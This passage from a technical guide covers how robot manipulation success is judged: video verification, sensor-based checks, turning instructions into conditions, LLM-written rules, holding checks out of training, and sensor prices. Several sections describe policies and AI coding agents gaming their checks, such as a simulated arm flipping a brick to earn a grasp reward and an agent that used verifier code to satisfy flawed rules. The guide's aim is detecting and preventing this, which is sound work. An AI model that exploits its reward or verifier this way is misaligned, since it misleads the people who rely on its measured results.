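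*ManipulationNet* lets each laboratory run its own robot, so the main concern is whether the submitted video is genuine and representative. The software registers each trial as soon as it starts, and each team gets a limited number, so teams can't submit only their best runs. The team must show a one-time code to the camera. At random moments during the trial, the server requests a hash (a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image) of the current video frame. The committee checks the code, the hashes and the timing before it scores the task. These precautions make it hard to substitute or edit a recording, but the committee still can't see anything the camera missed.

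*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reduced the time people spend on each attempt. One operator could supervise three low-cost robot stations at once, resetting the objects and labelling each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed. The researchers estimated afterwards that this took about 10 seconds of active work per attempt, or 7 hours for all 2,518. By comparison, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an evaluation of over 2,500 attempts that took more than 100 hours of human work, or roughly two and a half minutes each.

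The fast process had weaknesses. Operators labelled only 3.5% of attempts as suboptimal, so the three-way scale was almost a pass/fail scale. They had no fixed time limits, so a patient operator might have recorded a success where another would have stopped the robot. The researchers also discarded two attempts because an operator had set up the scene incorrectly. Errors in such labels can also affect later research. For example, Navasardyan and colleagues used a sample of these attempts to test learned judges in FailBench.

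### What video hides

A person watching a recording can miss the same physical details as a learned judge, such as a peg that stops just short of full insertion. Adding a second reviewer does not solve this problem, because the reviewers may both make the same mistake when the camera angle hides the gap.

Better recording conditions can make inspection easier. *ManipulationNet* uses a peg-insertion board made of transparent acrylic, partly to give a clear view of the peg in the hole. However, the tightest holes leave a clearance of only 0.02 mm, and the acrylic makes the task harder for the robot's cameras.

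For other tasks, someone has to examine the objects. After an attempt to insert a plug, the inspector should photograph the plug, measure any gap with a gauge, and then pull gently to test whether it holds. Pulling first could move a badly seated plug and destroy the evidence. In the battery task, the inspector would photograph the tote before moving anything aside to count.

Inspectors can check a subset of the attempts by hand to find out whether video is good enough for the rest. Suppose they examine 60 plugs that reviewers passed from video. If all 60 are fully seated, probably fewer than 5% of the video passes are false. If six are loose, the best estimate is 10%, and the engineer should either inspect more plugs by hand or add a sensor to the socket.

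## Instructions that instruments cannot check

An instrument can check an instruction only after somebody has turned the words into conditions on its readings. For "put the batteries in the left tote", this takes a few minutes and two scales. For "tidy the table", two people looking at the same table may disagree about whether the robot succeeded, and a better sensor would not settle the disagreement. Most instructions have some parts that an instrument can check and others that it can't.

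### Splitting an instruction into five parts

An engineer can start by asking five questions about the instruction:

| Part | Instruments that could settle it | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Which object? | Tags, a sensor on each object, or a known mass | Which tagged object the words refer to |
| What end state? | Scales, encoders, circuits or markers | The threshold, and how long the state has to last |
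| How is it done? | Force, position and contact readings throughout the attempt | What counts as one press, pour or wipe |
| What must not happen? | Force limits, sensors on other objects, a second scale for spills | Harms that nobody listed |
| What would the speaker accept? | None | Tolerances, exceptions and the purpose of the task |

For each part, the engineer writes down the words that express it, the measurement that would show whether it was met, and the threshold. Where the instruction gives no condition, the engineer either adds one or leaves that part unchecked, and records which. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides 16 household tasks in a similar way, describing each by its starting conditions, goal and process constraints (limits on how the robot may do the task).

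Here is the method applied to six instructions, from easiest to hardest:

| Instruction | Readings that could settle most of it | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pour 50 g of rice | Scales under both containers | How far from 50 g is acceptable |
| Plug in the cable | A circuit in the socket and the depth of the plug | Which cable and which socket |
| Open the middle drawer | An encoder on every drawer | How far counts as open |
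| Wipe the bowl three times | Force on the bowl and position of the hand, throughout | What counts as one wipe, and whether the bowl must end up clean |
| Put the jelly down without damaging it | Grip force throughout, and a scale under the jelly's final position | What counts as damage |
| Tidy the table | Markers or scales, for objects on a list | Nearly everything |

The rice instruction is the easiest to check because it specifies an amount. Even then, a cook might accept 45 g, while a company filling sealed packets might not. A success rule can also be much more lenient than the instruction. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to pour twelve marbles from one cup into another until the first was empty. An attempt could succeed with only six marbles in the second cup, which somebody who wanted them all moved might call a failure.

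### Connecting words to objects

A circuit can detect a plug in socket 3, but not whether the speaker meant socket 3. Somebody has to connect the words to the sensors, for instance by recording that "the middle drawer" means encoder 2. On a fixed workbench, a short list is enough, and the sensors can then detect when the robot has acted on the wrong object.

The list is harder to write when an instruction's meaning depends on the scene. Yu and colleagues told a robot to align a charger with the socket holes closest to its left arm. They had fixed the power strip in place, so the description always referred to the same socket. If somebody turned the strip round, the same words would refer to a different socket, and the rule would need a distance calculation each time.

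Some instructions refer to a whole set of objects. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of moving all the dishes to the sink when there are two on the table, where moving only one is not enough. A rule based on tags can check this if every dish has a tag, but if someone adds an untagged plate, the rule will pass an attempt that leaves it behind.

A success condition may need to define even a familiar object. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), a robot had to pick up a key attached to a ring and a tag, and the success condition allowed it to grasp any of the three. If the speaker doesn't name an object, the condition needs a default. In *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion*, Huerkamp, Dech and Beetz (2026) propose axioms for successful manipulation and test them on kitchen doors and drawers. They interpret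 "open" without a named container as a request to open any container in the kitchen. This default is clear, but a person who says "open it" usually has a particular container in mind.

### Sensing the whole attempt

A reading taken only at the end can't show how the robot did the task, and sometimes it can't show whether the robot did anything. One of Yu and colleagues' instructions was to pull a partly open drawer out another 5 cm and push it back. A successful attempt ends where it began, so the success condition requires the outward movement as well as the return. If an encoder records the opening *x*(*t*), starting from *x*₀, the rule could be

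max *x*(*t*) − *x*₀ ≥ 45 mm and |*x*(end) − *x*₀| ≤ 3 mm.

The 45 mm and 3 mm are invented tolerances that an engineer would have to choose.

Counting also needs a continuous record. *FM-VLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a policy a memory of the forces on the robot's wrist, then tested it on pressing a button or wiping a bowl one, two or three times. A press counted only if it was deep enough to make the button click. A round of wiping was one back-and-forth pass, with the sponge touching the bowl all the way from the left rim to the right. The robot failed if it did even one press or round too many or too few.

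The button is easy to instrument because each proper press causes a distinct event that a switch or microphone could count. For wiping, the rule has to combine several readings to identify each round. With a load cell under the bowl, a round could start when the hand is at the left rim and pressing down. It would count if the hand reached the right rim and came back before the force fell below a threshold. As with the bin-picking counts, one missed round makes the count wrong.

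The instruction has to be precise too. "Three times" could mean three strokes or three back-and-forth passes, which is six strokes. Li and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking for "back and forth for three rounds".

The results suggest that force readings are useful for counting. A policy that remembered force readings pressed the button correctly in 13 of 18 attempts, compared with 6 of 18 for one that remembered images. However, the image memory held only five frames per camera, 1.5 seconds apart, so it could miss a quick press between frames. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using a few widely spaced frames than against using cameras at all.

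A robot can wipe a bowl the correct number of times and still leave it dirty. For a whiteboard, Yu and colleagues instead required the writing to be gone, regardless of how the robot moved the eraser. A speaker who asks for three wipes may care about the number, the result or both, so an engineer has to ask which before choosing a sensor.

The jelly needs a limit that holds throughout the attempt. Yu and colleagues' jelly weighed 26.4 g, and they used a friction coefficient of 0.6 in simulation. With those figures, each of two fingers has to press with at least

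0.0264 × 9.81 / (2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.22 newtons

to lift it. An engineer could find the upper limit by squeezing spare jellies until they tear. Suppose that the limit is 0.8 newtons per finger. The condition that the force *F*(*t*) never exceeds it is a simple example of temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold, eventually happen or happen in a certain order. Wan and colleagues explain that such a rule can return a margin as well as a verdict. Here the margin is the smallest value of 0.8 − *F*(*t*). An attempt with a peak force of 0.6 newtons passes with a margin of 0.2, and one with a peak of 0.9 fails with a margin of −0.1.

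Checking a limit this low requires sensors in the fingertips, because force estimates from joint torques drift by more than the limit. The real robot arms that Yu and colleagues used had no contact-force sensors, so a person watched the video for visible crushing.

Even a good force sensor measures a cause of damage, not the damage itself. A softer jelly might tear at 0.7 newtons. Weighing has a similar limitation. Zeng and colleagues asked a robot to pick up a potato chip and counted the attempt as a success only if the chip stayed unbroken. A sensitive scale could detect a missing piece but not a crack, because a cracked chip weighs the same as a whole one.

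Neither the chip instruction nor the jelly instruction mentioned damage, although both success conditions ruled it out. People leave most prohibitions unsaid because they seem obvious. An engineer can add sensors for the most likely harms and check for the rest in the audit sample.

### Words without an agreed threshold

Some words are difficult to check even when the object is clear and sensors record the whole attempt. "Open" is a mild case. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, the simulated drawer had to be open by 54 mm. Huerkamp and colleagues count a container as open at 90% of its full travel, which would be 360 mm for a drawer that slides 400 mm. An attempt with a correct encoder reading of 61 mm would pass the first rule and fail the second. The better threshold depends on what the speaker wants to take out of the drawer.

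People may apply even a clear-sounding condition loosely. Yu and colleagues required all the writing on the whiteboard to be erased, but they accepted real-world attempts that left faint marks. They acknowledge that another observer might have judged some of these differently. The simulation tested the same written condition differently, removing each patch of ink once the eraser had rubbed it enough according to a formula based on force and movement.

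"Tidy" is harder still, because it doesn't specify which objects should move, where they belong or what the robot must leave alone. A scale under the table could confirm that nothing remained on it, but a robot that swept everything onto the floor would also pass. Zeng and colleagues used a related instruction, to sort the items on a table into "the appropriate containers". The task counted as a success if crumpled paper lay in the bin and a pump bottle stood in the basket. Scales and tags could check this, because someone who knew the two objects had already decided which container was appropriate for each.

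An engineer can do the same for the table by listing every object and its place. The check then tests a narrower instruction than the speaker gave, and it doesn't cover unlisted objects, such as a newspaper somebody leaves on the table.

Two people can agree on every measurement of a table and still disagree about whether it is tidy. Their disagreement limits how closely any check can match their judgments. If they disagree on 20% of attempts, a pass/fail check can match only one of them on each of those attempts, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 80% + 20%/2, or 90%. For such an instruction, reporting several people's verdicts is more informative than choosing a threshold and presenting the result as a measurement.

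### From errors of perception to errors of specification

These difficulties support a general argument against relying on physical checks, which is that every check uses a proxy chosen by a person. Someone who asks a robot to plug in a cable wants a device to work, and no instrument measures that wish directly, so somebody has to choose a quantity, such as voltage, and a threshold. If the proxy doesn't match the task, even a perfect reading can produce a wrong verdict. Replacing a learned judge with an instrument therefore avoids errors from misreading the scene but introduces errors from misstating the task.

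*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) provides strong evidence for this argument because the rules it studied had a simulator's exact record of every object. For 142 tasks from three benchmarks, an AI agent compared the instruction with the rule's code. It proposed 568 situations that the rules might misjudge and tried to create them in the simulator. In 183 cases, the rule gave the verdict the agent had predicted. A second model reviewed images of those cases to check whether the verdict was wrong. This left 61 distinct flaws in 49 tasks, and two people confirmed all 61 flaws. Forty caused false passes and 21 caused false fails.

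| Problem with the rule | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a condition | 17 | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot has lifted it |
| Adds a condition | 15 | The digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same |
| Uses an indirect signal | 16 | An object counts as released as soon as the gripper receives the command to open |
| Allows too much | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
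| Decides too early | 3 | A stack of blocks passes while it is falling |

In 32 of the 61 cases, the rule omitted or added a condition, so more accurate measurement would not have helped. Success conditions written for real robots can also require more than the instruction does. Zeng and colleagues told a robot to find the drawer with a sticker inside and to open each drawer at most once, but the success condition also required the robot to close the other drawers.

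To find out how much the flaws mattered, Song and colleagues repaired the rules and scored the same attempts again. For five policies on all 50 tasks of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed. On another benchmark, up to 9.1% changed, but that test included only tasks with known flaws. The policies' ranking stayed the same on every benchmark. These figures don't account for flaws that the audit missed.

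However, errors in a written rule are easier to find and correct than errors in a learned judge. Song and colleagues could trace each flaw to particular lines of code, change them and run the new rule on old attempts. They also confirmed that the repaired rules still passed 1,233 attempts by programs written to do the tasks correctly. The audit cost an average of $0.78 in model fees and took 18 minutes per task. Nobody can trace a learned judge's errors this way, and rewording its prompt to correct one mistake may cause others.

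A written rule also gives the same verdict for the same readings even as the policy changes, but its error rate can still depend on the policy, as a learned judge's can. In a bell-pressing task, the original rule passed attempts in which the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. When Song and colleagues fixed this flaw, the LingBot-VA policy kept all its successes, but the X-VLA policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% and the π0.5 policy's fell to zero.

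The main advantage of a written rule is that an engineer can work out which situations it will pass before any policy reaches them, but this helps only if someone does that analysis. The benchmarks' developers published these rules with flaws. Successful demonstrations could not expose most of the false passes, because a demonstration that completes the whole task satisfies even a rule with a missing condition.

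Huerkamp and colleagues propose axioms that make a rule's assumptions especially easy to inspect. A motion achieves a task if the final state satisfies the request, the motion would cause that state under a stated model of physics, and the robot can perform the motion. Their definition of a task can also include forbidden motions. If a physical quantity lies outside the range in which the model is reliable, the system gives no verdict. It tests the three conditions separately, so it can report whether a failure comes from the goal, the physics or the robot's limits.

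In kitchen tests, the system found that a PR2 robot could open 38 of 44 closed doors and drawers. But it assessed planned motions, using a model that covered only how the robot and furniture move, and the paper points out that a real door might be glued shut. Checking a real attempt would require a sensor on the door. Even with the axioms, somebody had to decide that "open" means 90%.

### Having a language model write the rule

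One of the main drawbacks of physical measurement is that someone must write a new rule for every instruction, but a language model can do much of this work. The model receives the instruction and a list of sensors, and writes conditions that an ordinary program then checks. Unlike a learned judge, it interprets the instruction only once and never sees the robot's attempts.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions into temporal logic and uses context to work out, for example, that "blue one" refers to a blue sofa. The translation needs to be checked, because a mistake about the object or the order of events changes the task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested how well six language models translated informal goals written by video game testers into PDDL, a formal language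 for planning. The researchers report significant progress but also occasional failures, which they attribute to ambiguous wording and to limitations in how the formal description represented the game. A list of sensors can have similar limitations. If no sensor measures cleanliness, a model may translate "clean the bowl" into a number of wipes.

The largest example, *RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents to turn robot videos into 10,807 simulated tasks, each with an instruction and a rule for judging success. A separate agent matched every condition about the task to a phrase in the instruction, and every promised outcome to a measurement. It also considered a plausible failure that the rule should reject and a different valid method that the rule should accept. Ten experts then checked the 500 tasks set aside for testing.

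The test rules that listed their conditions explicitly had a median of six. One condition might be that the lid is open, and another that the grippers have let go. If the model got each condition right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all six right in only 83% of rules (0.97⁶).

Liu and colleagues also made translation easier by having the agents write the instructions together with the rules. The median test instruction is 39 words long and specifies details such as whether the robot must release the object. People seldom give a robot such complete instructions, so the project is better evidence for translating detailed descriptions than for translating requests like "tidy the table".

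This approach can bring a learned judge back in, because the translation depends on a model's judgement of what the speaker meant. If the model connects "the middle drawer" to the wrong encoder, the check will measure the wrong drawer in every attempt, whereas a visual judge might make the mistake only sometimes. But a person can find this error before training by reading one line or opening the drawer by hand.

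A checking system can also end up relying on a learned judge when no sensor measures a condition. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a language model turns an instruction into simple conditions, each with its own classifier. A classifier that used camera images to decide whether a towel is folded would still be a learned judge. That narrower question may be easier to answer than "Did the robot succeed?", but the classifier would need the same precautions as any other learned judge.

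Models can also help review rules. In Song and colleagues' audit, the visual review rejected about two thirds of the 183 suspected flaws. People examined a random 50 of these rejections and found no real flaws, so probably fewer than 6% of the rejections were mistakes. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many flaws the first agent missed. Some checks of model-written code are much weaker. Wan and colleagues report that some systems test only whether the code runs, not whether it matches the instruction.

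For a real workbench, an engineer could use a language model in this way:

1. Have the model write each condition beside the phrase it comes from, and mark any phrase that no sensor can check.
2. Have a person write down what the instruction requires before seeing the model's conditions. Song and colleagues also kept these two descriptions separate, so that the rule would not influence how their agent interpreted the task.
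3. Compare the two lists, looking for missing conditions as well as unnecessary ones.
4. Stage a plausible failure and an unusual success by hand, and confirm that the rule judges both correctly.
5. Fix the rule and the list of sensors before the attempts begin.

For "wipe the bowl three times", the result should include a wipe count based on force and position, and a note that no sensor checks whether the bowl is clean. A person can then inspect the bowl, or a learned judge can if the engineer has measured its accuracy on bowls this robot has wiped.

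## Keeping the check out of the training loop

An encoder on a drawer can be used as a reward, as a way to choose checkpoints, or as a held-out check. Using its reading as the reward improves the policy directly, but a higher reading is then weak evidence of success because the policy was trained to raise it. Using the reading to choose which checkpoint to keep favours checkpoints that were lucky or that benefit from the sensor's errors. If the encoder is used only as a held-out check, the policy doesn't learn from its readings, but they remain good evidence of whether the policy is improving.

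### Exploiting an exact measurement

A policy can exploit a physical measurement, just as it can exploit a learned judge. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes training a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm almost never stacked the bricks by chance, so the researchers added rewards for partial progress. At each time step, the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingertips close to the brick, 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked. The researchers assumed that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

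In one version, the program calculated the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. DeepMind (2020), where the researchers worked, later described the rewarded quantity as the height of the brick's underside, which is higher when the brick is upside down. The simulator provided that height exactly, so a more accurate sensor would not have fixed the mistake of treating it as proof of a grasp.

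Other policies did not stack the brick, because the reward for holding it stopped before the reward for stacking began. If that gap lasted ten steps, a policy would lose 2.5 in reward and earn it back within four steps once the bricks were stacked. But a policy that has hardly ever stacked the bricks has little experience of that gain. Popov and colleagues found that they could drop the partial rewards if they started attempts partway through a successful run. The arm then learned from the stacking reward alone, so there was no grasping reward to exploit.

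Policies can also exploit a faulty sensor. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulated a robot whose sensor malfunctioned during hard contact. When the robot moved fast enough and hit the ground hard enough, its reward included a bonus of ten times the contact force. A standard learning algorithm trained with this bonus performed worse than one trained without it. The researchers could measure the difference because they kept the reward without the bonus as a separate score.

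In another of the paper's tests, a robot could corrupt its reward by moving to one small region, as if holding down a button. This behavior was hard to discover by chance, but the algorithm consistently learned it once the goal of a single attempt happened to lie there. A robot that accidentally leans on a tote's scale could likewise learn to press on it.

### Twenty equal checkpoints

Choosing a checkpoint by its score can mislead an engineer even if the instrument is perfect. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all truly succeed 70% of the time, and the engineer tests each on 50 attempts. Each score has a standard error of

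√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average almost 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, so the best checkpoint will score about 82%. The engineer would report an improvement of 12 points that does not exist.

The table shows the average best score when every checkpoint truly succeeds 70% of the time:

| Checkpoints compared | 50 attempts each | 200 attempts each |
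|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 77% | 74% |
| 20 | 82% | 76% |
| 100 | 85% | 78% |

Real checkpoints differ, so choosing between them is still worthwhile. If their true success rates varied around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 20 would score about 85% on 50 attempts and have a true success rate of about 76%. Choosing it would gain 6 points of real performance, and luck would add almost 10 more to its score.

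The final figure therefore has to come from fresh attempts, made after the engineer has chosen the checkpoint. With 200 attempts, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If the result is disappointing and the engineer switches to another checkpoint, those attempts have influenced the selection, so the new checkpoint needs fresh ones. The engineer can also fix the checkpoint in advance. In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues always tested the policy from the 40th and last round of training, so they could not pick a checkpoint that had scored well by luck.

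New attempts correct for luck but not for the instrument's errors. If one checkpoint tends to rest the gripper on the tote, the extra force on the scale will raise its score again. These errors can also influence the policy whenever an engineer changes something in response to the held-out check. An engineer who tries 20 changes and keeps each one that raises the held-out score is effectively training against the check by hand.

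It is therefore best to set before training how often to consult the check, and to use the results only to decide whether to continue or stop training. If the engineer has used the check to make other choices, the final figure should also come from a different check, such as hands-on inspection of an audit sample.

### Who counted ENPIRE's successes

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) describes eight stations, each with two real robot arms, where AI coding agents wrote the checks as well as improving the policies. People first recorded a few minutes of successes and failures for a task, and the agents then wrote a program to tell them apart. For inserting pins into 4 mm holes, the program combined the pin's alignment in the camera image, the height of the robot's hand and an estimate of force. For fastening a zip tie, it used two cameras to check whether the strap had gone through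 the head. The researchers tested the zip-tie program on labelled images that the agents could not train on.

The researchers then froze the checks. The agents could rewrite the training code and try different learning methods, but they could not change how the system measured success. The agents improved the policies to a reported success rate of 99% on tasks such as inserting a pin and cutting a zip tie.

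The frozen checks provided the reward, determined which ideas the agents kept, and counted the successes. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page describes the scoring as working "without human judgment", and the paper's description of its tests doesn't mention people counting successes separately. The 99% is therefore the share of attempts that passed the checks.

The true rate may be close to that, especially for pin insertion, where the check combines three kinds of evidence. But the checks' accuracy on the first few minutes of examples does not show how well they judge attempts by a policy that has since trained against them. A person could have tested this by examining 60 of the final policy's attempts that passed the checks.

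The definition of success also matters, because an attempt counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a 44% success rate per try would be enough to reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tries are not independent, because the robot responds to its previous failure, and they consider this recovery part of the skill. But extra tries also create more chances for an error in the check. If it wrongly passed 2% of failed tries and a pass ended the attempt, a policy that never inserted a pin would still score about 15%.

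For pin insertion, the agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. This is easier than it seems if they can keep trying until they succeed. A policy that passes 95% of attempts has only an 8% chance of passing the next 50, but it will produce a run of 50 after about 240 attempts on average.

NVIDIA's curve of the agents' progress shows their average best success rate, so it is also open to selection bias. One step on the curve, labelled "Re-evaluate", adds 12.5 percentage points, more than any of the five named changes to training or control. NVIDIA does not explain that step. If the agents only retested an existing policy, the increase came from chance or a change in the measurement, not from better training.

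### Hiding the rule

Freezing a check stops an agent from rewriting it, but the agent may still learn how it works. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in simulation. One AI agent controlled a robot by writing code, and a second used the results to build a library of skills and notes for the first. The study compared two versions of the second agent. One was told only whether each attempt had passed, and the other also received partial scores and the code that decided success.

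On 16 tasks whose success rules did not match the instructions, an agent with access to the code succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% for an agent without it. In one task, the robot had to press a blue button exactly twice at a particular point in a sequence, which the instruction never mentioned. The researchers rewrote the rules to follow the instructions more closely and rescored the same attempts. The agent with access to the code now scored 45.0% and the one without it 47.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent with access had mostly learned from the code how to satisfy the original rules.

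On nine tasks whose rules already matched the instructions, the agent without access to the code did about as well as the agent with access (83.3% against 80.6%). Hiding the code of a good success rule therefore seems to do little harm to performance, even if the learner still receives the verdicts.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, also hides the verdicts. A check scores each attempt after it ends and returns nothing to the agent. The agent has to declare when it has finished, so the researchers can compare its claims with the verdicts.

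Readers often cannot tell from a paper which of these arrangements the researchers used. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and laboratories, found that researchers rarely report what the agent could learn about the judge or how often the judge was wrong.

### A panel the policy never trained against

Wan and colleagues propose scoring every checkpoint with both the training judge and a panel of checks that the policy has never trained against. The panel examines the attempts that the training judge passed, and the researchers report the fraction it rejects. If that fraction rises during training, the policy is probably learning to exploit the judge.

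They also propose a figure for how much of the improvement is real:

confirmed share = change in the panel's score / change in the training judge's score,

where each change is from the first checkpoint to the last. If the judge's pass rate rises from 54% to 80% while the panel's rises from 40% to 50%, the panel confirms 10/26, or 38%, of the gain. A negative result means that the policy got worse by the panel's standards while its reward rose. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both changes as well as the ratio, because the ratio is unreliable when the judge's score has hardly changed.

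The panel's members need to make different mistakes from the training judge. RoboReward 8B would have been a poor choice for checking the drawer policies trained against Robometer, because both tended to confuse the middle and upper drawers. A single encoder would have been more useful than several similar vision-language models.

A good ratio can hide a serious failure. In the main drawer experiment, training raised Robometer's mean score by 0.137 and the measured share of successes by 0.102, so the confirmed share was 74%, which looks fairly healthy. Wrong-object failures also rose by almost 11 percentage points, which the panel can detect only if it counts each important kind of failure separately.

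### Monitoring the gap

An engineer can turn the panel's comparison into a rule for stopping training. At each planned checkpoint, the learned judge and the instrument assess the same attempts, and the engineer plots the judge's pass rate against the measured success rate. The two rates usually differ, even at the start. In the battery example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 passed 54% of attempts when only 40% had succeeded, a gap of 14 percentage points.

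If the judge's accuracy stayed the same, the gap would shrink as the policy improved, because there would be fewer failures to pass by mistake. When the measured success rate is *m*, the expected gap is

(1 − specificity) × (1 − *m*) − (1 − sensitivity) × *m*.

The engineer subtracts this from the actual gap to get the excess. Here is an invented training run with that judge:

| Checkpoint | Judge's pass rate | Measured success | Gap | Expected gap | Excess |
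|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54% | 40% | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 46% | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 68% | 51% | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 82% | 52% | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The judge's pass rate rises steadily, but the policy hardly improves after checkpoint 2, so the judge is passing failed attempts.

The limit has to allow for chance. With 200 attempts at each checkpoint, the excess in this example has a standard error of about 4 points. If the engineer stopped training whenever the excess passed 1.64 standard errors, each comparison would have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten independent comparisons would have a 40% chance of at least one. Raising the limit to 2.58 standard errors, or about 10 points, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% and would still stop training at checkpoint 3. With 800 attempts per checkpoint, the limit could be 5 points.

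The gap between Robometer's mean score and the success rate would probably not have stopped the drawer training on its own, because both were rising and the gap grew by only 3.5 points. The engineer should therefore also plot wrong-object failures and give them their own limit. With 200 attempts per checkpoint and a starting rate of 14%, a reasonable limit would be a rise of 9 points, which the drawer experiment exceeded.

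When either figure passes its limit, the engineer should:

1. Pause training, test the instrument with a known mass or position, and repeat the comparison on fresh attempts.
2. If the problem remains, have a person examine about 30 attempts on which the judge and the instrument disagree. The cause may be the judge, the instrument or the written success condition.
3. If the judge is at fault, return to the last checkpoint at which both figures were below half their limits. In the example, if wrong-object failures were also low, that would be checkpoint 1.
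4. Repair the judge, for instance with another camera view or with labelled examples of the failure. Then repeat the four-step check on that checkpoint's attempts, and continue only if the judge passes.
5. Measure the repaired judge's sensitivity and specificity, and use them to calculate new expected gaps.

People should label the examples used to repair the judge. If the engineer trains the judge on the instrument's results instead, the judge can learn the instrument's errors and pass them on to the policy. The instrument is then no longer a held-out check.

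### The cost of withholding a good signal

An engineer may object that keeping the most reliable signal out of training wastes it. The drawer experiment supports this objection, since the measured opening was a better reward than Robometer's scores. If the encoder had been used only for monitoring, it would have recorded the policy's faults accurately, but the policy would have been worse.

Keeping a sensor's results out of training does not necessarily require more attempts, since the sensor can record the attempts the robot already makes for training. Each drawer run used 5,040 attempts, enough for ten comparisons of about 500 attempts each. The policy loses only the information in the sensor's results.

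Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much of the task the measurement covers. If the measurement covers nearly all of the success condition and the robot has few ways to fake it, the engineer should use it as the reward and hold out something else, such as human inspection. If it covers only part of the task and a learned judge has passed the check on the starting policy's attempts, it makes more sense to train with the judge and hold out the measurement.

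To hold out a check, the engineer has to keep all of its results out of training. Suppose the engineer withholds the scale's results on a random fifth of the attempts and uses the rest as rewards. The policy can still learn to press on the tote from the other four fifths, and the withheld readings will contain the same error.

A better option is to use some sensors for the reward and hold out others as a check. For the batteries, the reward could be the mass gained by the left tote, and the check could be the mass lost from the starting tote. Pressing on the left tote would raise the reward without changing the other reading. For a plug, the reward could use depth and force, and the check could use the circuit in the socket. The best sensor to hold out is usually the one that shares the fewest errors with the reward. Both tote scales measure only mass, so a person still needs to inspect some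 attempts.

The engineer can also fit sensors to only some of the tasks. A laboratory that trains one policy on 20 tasks might measure four of them and use a learned judge as the reward for all 20. The measurements would show whether the policy had learned to exploit the judge on those four tasks, but would provide little evidence about the others. In the stacking experiment, Robometer caused more wrong-object failures in only one of three arrangements of the same task. If the policy exploits the judge on four of the 20 tasks, a random choice of four tasks to measure will include none of the exploited ones 38% of the time. It is therefore better to measure the tasks where exploitation is most likely, such as those with several similar drawers or with a gripper that hides the object from the camera.

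## Choosing a check by what it costs

An engineer with 20 robot tasks rarely has the time or money to fit sensors to all of them. Whether a sensor is worthwhile depends on the price of the hardware, the hours needed to install and calibrate it for each task, its upkeep, the cost of each verdict, and the damage caused by wrong verdicts.

An automatic check saves labour only if nobody has to be present for another reason. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the time, joint movement and human help each attempt took while a low-cost arm moved a cube into a tray and back. A camera program judged the attempts, but a person still had to help whenever the arm knocked the cube out of reach. If a person already has to reset the scene after every attempt, noting whether it succeeded adds only a few seconds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends a cost per success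 that includes failed attempts and human help.

Software also takes work to set up. Telrandhe and Sharma's program needed three corrections before it was reliable. It misplaced cubes because of perspective, counted cubes the arm was still carrying over the tray, and missed successes when the arm hid the tray.

### Prices

Scales are among the cheapest instruments. SparkFun's *Load Cell* page lists a 10 kg cell for $12.95, and SparkFun sells an amplifier for $11.50, so the sensors for two totes cost about $49, plus a small computer and the mounts. Cheap cells need some upkeep. A 10 °C temperature change can shift the zero point of a similar $19.95 SparkFun cell by 0.2% of its range. On a 10 kg cell that is 20 g, almost the mass of a battery. Software can zero the scales before each attempt, but a person has to test them occasionally with a known mass.

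Printed tags cost pennies, so the camera is the main expense. *Delta6* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier force sensor made from printed markers and a colour camera, whose parts cost about $50 excluding the computer. A camera filming a tagged drawer should cost about the same.

Commercial wrist force sensors are much more expensive. Unchained Robotics lists the *Bota Systems SensONE Cobot Kit* at €4,866 before tax, and Automation Distribution lists the *Robotiq FTS-300-S-KIT-001 FT 300-S Sensor Standard Kit* at $10,188.75. Feng and colleagues built their own sensor for about $583, including a $249 computer. Their sensor handles forces up to about 25 newtons, so it could not enforce the 30-newton limit in the plug example. *ShapeForce* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses about $6 of printed material and a wrist camera, which many robots already have. The device shows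 changes in force, which is enough to detect contact, but it must be calibrated against a real force sensor to give readings in newtons.

Motion capture needs several cameras. OptiTrack's cheapest costs $659, and its *Robotics Brochure 2025* (2025) lists prices up to $10,999. Six mid-range OptiTrack cameras at $2,499 each cost almost $15,000 before software and cabling.

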